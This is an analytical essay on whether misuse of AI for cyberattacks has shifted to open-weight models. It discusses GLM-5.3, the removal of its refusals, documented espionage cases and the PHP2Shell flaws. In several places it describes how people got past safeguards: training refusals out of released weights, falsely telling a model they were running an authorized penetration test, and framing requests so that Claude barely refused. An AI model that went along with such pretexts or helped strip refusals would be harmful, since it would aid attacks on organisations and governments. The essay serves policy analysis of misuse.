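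The cost of removing refusals is probably the best measure of a defence. If a new defence made GLM-5.3's refusals 100 times as expensive to remove, Anthropic's figure of $4,400 would become $440,000. That would stop hobbyists and most startups, but a government could still pay. The defence might last months or years against people who act alone, but once anyone leaked the altered weights, everyone else could get them for free.

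### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Finally, a developer can announce a model but delay releasing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. No American rule required the delay. In August, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reports that it didn't cover open-source models.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic undid most of it for $4,400. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model after release. The delay achieved almost nothing in terms of how long the safeguards lasted, since a version without refusals was on sale within days.

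The delay could do more good by giving defenders a head start. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of critical or high severity, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But many of the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports took more than 90 days. Two weeks is enough for a company with a full-time security team to fix its worst problems, but far too short for volunteers or for a hospital that has to test each update before installing it.

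## Whether misuse has moved to open-weight models

Much more is known about what open-weight models can do than about who misuses them. A hosting company can search its logs for misuse and report what it finds. But when an attacker runs a model privately, outsiders learn which model it was only if a victim notices the attack and investigators find traces the attacker left behind.

An invented example shows how far this difference in detection rates can distort the record. Suppose 100 people misuse hosted models and 100 misuse private ones. The hosts catch and report 30 of their cases, while investigators identify the model in two of the private ones. The next year, 50 people switch from hosted models to private ones. At the same detection rates, the record now shows 15 hosted cases and three private ones. Known cases have fallen from 32 to 18 and most still involve hosted models, although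 total misuse hasn't changed and three-quarters of it is now private.

Some companies also see misuse without reporting it. Lee notes in *Dark models* (2026) that the developers of Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. Misuse of DeepSeek's own online service would therefore be missing from the public record too.

The main cases from 2025 and 2026 reflect these differences.

| Case | Model | How the model became known |
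|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Claude | Anthropic saw it on its own service |
| Surveillance and weapons projects, reported September 2026 | Claude | Anthropic saw it on its own service |
| Attacks on organisations in Asia, May 2026 | Mainly a DeepSeek model | The attacker's AI agent exposed its own files |
| Theft of Taiwanese government records, July 2026 | Unknown | Investigators couldn't identify it |
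| Attacks by Chinese state-affiliated groups, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek and other open-weight models | A research firm studied the groups but couldn't always identify the model |

### Misuse that hosts found

The 2025 spying campaign is good evidence that some serious attackers use services that monitor them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the group built a system around Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The system split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to separate Claude agents. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to the website State of AI. Anthropic believes a state sponsored the group, so the group could presumably have afforded its own machines. It still chose a service run by an American company, which detected the group and banned it. But open-weight models were further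 behind at the time, so a similar group might choose differently now.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) refers to newer cases in which its threat intelligence team found people using Claude for surveillance and to develop conventional weapons, including drones. Anthropic has added classifiers to block these uses.

Its tests suggest that switching to the open-weight Kimi K3 would hurt a banned weapons developer a lot but might barely affect a banned user who tracks people. In simulated flights, drone software written by Claude Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of launches, compared with 1.6% for software written by Kimi K3. But when models estimated where people lived from a week of their posts, Kimi K3's median error was 26 km, not much worse than Mythos Preview's 20 km.

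Other misusers stay with a host because it rarely refuses them. Lawfare describes a hacker who met very little resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 just by framing requests well. Lawfare argues that the same person could now do as well by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on a local machine. That may be right, but someone who is rarely refused has little reason to switch. Stronger safeguards would give such people a reason to leave, and the host could then no longer monitor them.

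A count of attacks involving closed models would also include some that no customer carried out. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, so it isn't evidence of which models criminals prefer.

### Attacks that involved open-weight models

In the best-documented case, a Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks on its own, and sent it orders through Telegram. The case came to light because the agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, according to IT Brew. This let Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, read the agent's configuration files and the hacker's instructions to the models.

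In another case, the security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations with an AI agent to reconstruct intrusions at six Mexican government bodies around New Year 2026. A more careful attacker would leave neither kind of evidence.

The hacker in the DeepSeek case had also set up several other Chinese models and made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. Unit 42 thought the hacker was comparing tools, and Poireault mentions no ban or refusal that might have driven the hacker away from the American companies.

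The case is also weak evidence of what an open-weight model adds to an attack. The break-ins the agent attempted by itself failed because the targets required a login or had disabled automatic access. The hacker did the damage by hand, including stealing data through a known flaw in Citrix network equipment.

The hacker's use of a DeepSeek model does not show that the hacker had a private copy, because DeepSeek also hosts its models for customers and the agent could have sent its requests to DeepSeek.

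It is even less clear whether the July attack on Taiwan used an open-weight model. Over four days, up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop reported that the attackers had used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, couldn't determine which model they had used. The confusion may come from the software around the model, which was open source. The attackers built their system from two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Such programs can also send requests to a closed model.

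The attackers falsely told the model that they were carrying out an "authorized penetration test", which suggests that it could still refuse requests. They wouldn't have needed the lie if they had trained the refusals away. They may have been using a hosted model or an unaltered open-weight model.

The strongest evidence of a wider trend comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hackers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites TeamT5's finding that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The company said DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and hackers can customise them. Its chief analyst told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails".

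Weak safeguards would attract people whom other providers had refused, which partly supports the displacement argument. But a Chinese state group may never have depended on American models, and good performance and easy customisation would attract it anyway.

AI may not explain the whole increase, since the groups could have grown or received new orders over the same period. Large-scale hacking also predates AI agents. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that operated from 2018 to June 2026 and scanned for targets with a network of machines that people had designed.

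Hackers would use open-weight models in some attacks even if refusals and bans had driven nobody to them, because these models are so widely used. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models. In August, seven of the ten most-used models there were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, but hackers who picked models for the same reasons as other programmers would often choose one of these.

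### Little visible harm by early October

In a post on 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open-weight models. He looked for signs of harm rather than asking which models attackers used. By that date, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, as Blanco notes in *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Lambert began with the April warnings about Mythos Preview, including one podcast host's claim that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. GLM-5.3 had since made similar abilities available to everyone, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that a Mythos leak in April would have led to more attacks but left the world "more or less fine". The warnings of crippling attacks were in effect a testable prediction, which Lambert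 expected to fail.

The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence, because six weeks is a short time for an attack to become public. Unit 42 published its report 12 weeks after the activity it observed on 5 May. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the 2025 spying campaign, even though it had the logs. Even if someone had attacked a company with GLM-5.3 on the day the model was released, the attack might not have been reported by 6 October, and a report might not have named the model.

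The lack of a visible disaster is better evidence. If attackers had shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, everyone would have noticed, whichever model they had used. Lambert's doubts about an immediate catastrophe are therefore better supported than Lambert's suggestion that little had changed.

### What AI had to do with "Black October"

Two weeks later, a series of serious software flaws became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". The best known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. Together known as PHP2Shell, they let an attacker take over a web server without a password (Sabin, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, 2026).

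AI helped find the two PHP flaws, but the known finders were researchers using a closed model. OpenAI said that the company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). OpenAI also said that frontier AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). OpenAI benefits from these claims, and an attacker could have found the flaws earlier without revealing it. Still, no published evidence connects their discovery to an open-weight model.

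The repair shows how quickly such a secret can spread. The PHP maintainers had planned to distribute a fix before announcing the flaws, but it came out more than six hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, who had decided to release repaired versions early. One of the original researchers had told Lorenc's team the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP, and the team independently found the same flaw that night. Attackers with a similar hint might have found it nearly as fast.

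On 21 October, Wikipedia and the forum 4chan took some services offline, and government agencies and media organisations shut down sites. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), most of this disruption was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

Real attacks followed within a week. Hackers linked to China used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government, as Corvin reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026). AI could have helped them write the attack, since the security company Wiz said that exploiting the flaws took an unusually complex chain of steps. But the flaws and their fixes were public by then, so skilled people could also have written the attack from those. The breach doesn't show whether the hackers used AI or, if they did, which model.

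The other incidents of the autumn have even weaker links to AI. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, an attack on the AI software LiteLLM, breaches at several other companies, and a halt to American flights caused by a router upgrade. Thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before they had language models, so the Binance theft is little evidence of AI misuse unless investigators find that the thieves used AI.

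The events of October therefore suggested that AI had become very good at finding flaws, but they weren't evidence that misuse had moved to open-weight models.

### Lambert's second thoughts

In a podcast on 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity (Lambert, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, 2026). Five days later, Lambert largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it" (Lambert, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

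Lambert's main defence was that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the page online and get victims to open it. This is an obstacle, but scammers get people to open links every day, so it will protect Firefox users much less than fixing the flaw quickly would.

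Lambert also regretted not defining "fine" more precisely. The software industry now faced expensive and difficult changes, which "fine" understated for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. The concession was fair, but the original prediction is still hard to score, because after a year of emergency repairs and costly thefts, Lambert could call the result an acceleration while a critic called it a disaster.

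### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) contains nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. Casper and colleagues tried to make predictions that events can clearly prove wrong. The paper also describes two hypothetical attacks. Harvard's Belfer Center published it six days before PHP2Shell became public.

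The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Including distributors makes sense for open-weight models because, once a developer has published the weights, the company hosting them may be the only one still able to refuse someone a copy.

The October breaches don't test predictions about terrorism, because breaking into a government-linked network is more likely to be spying. Even after a terrorist attack, investigators could check a prediction about the kind of model used only if they could identify the model. The Taiwan case shows that they may fail to identify it even when they know AI agents did much of the work.

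### Evidence that would settle the question

None of the cases above shows a person switching to an open-weight model after a refusal or ban, so the share of blocked attempts that move, *s* in the earlier formula, is still unknown. The cases do show that people misuse both open-weight and closed models. Saxe expected attackers to rely little on closed models, which fits TeamT5's account of Chinese state groups but not the misuse Anthropic keeps finding on its own service. Most likely, many attackers use whatever is convenient and works, and enforcement is one of several reasons for their choice.

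Better incident reports would help most in showing whether misuse has moved to open-weight models. Investigators could name the model and state how they identified it, whether the attackers ran it themselves, and whether anyone had removed its refusals. They should also be free to answer "unknown", so that nobody assumes an attack used an open-weight model just because the agent software was open-source.

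Responding to testing failures at leading AI companies, Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could require AI incident reports. A similar requirement could cover attacks by outsiders, but investigators would often be unable to identify the model used, because a victim's records show what the attacker did to the network and seldom include the attacker's prompts.

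Following up banned accounts would measure displacement more directly. When a provider bans a hacker, it often has samples of the hacker's code and the addresses of the servers involved. It could share these with security companies, which would look for the same code and servers in later attacks and try to identify the new model. This would give only a minimum for *s*, because some hackers would change their tools and others would escape notice. Recording when each hacker first used an open-weight model would also be important, since someone already using one before the ban didn't move because of it.

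Changes in safeguards offer another test. Anthropic put a stricter cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 when the model returned on 1 July 2026. If blocked users moved to other hosts, companies that run open-weight models should have seen malicious requests grow faster than usual in the following days. The test would miss people who run models privately. DeepSeek and other companies that host open-weight models would have to search their logs and publish the results, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for their own services.
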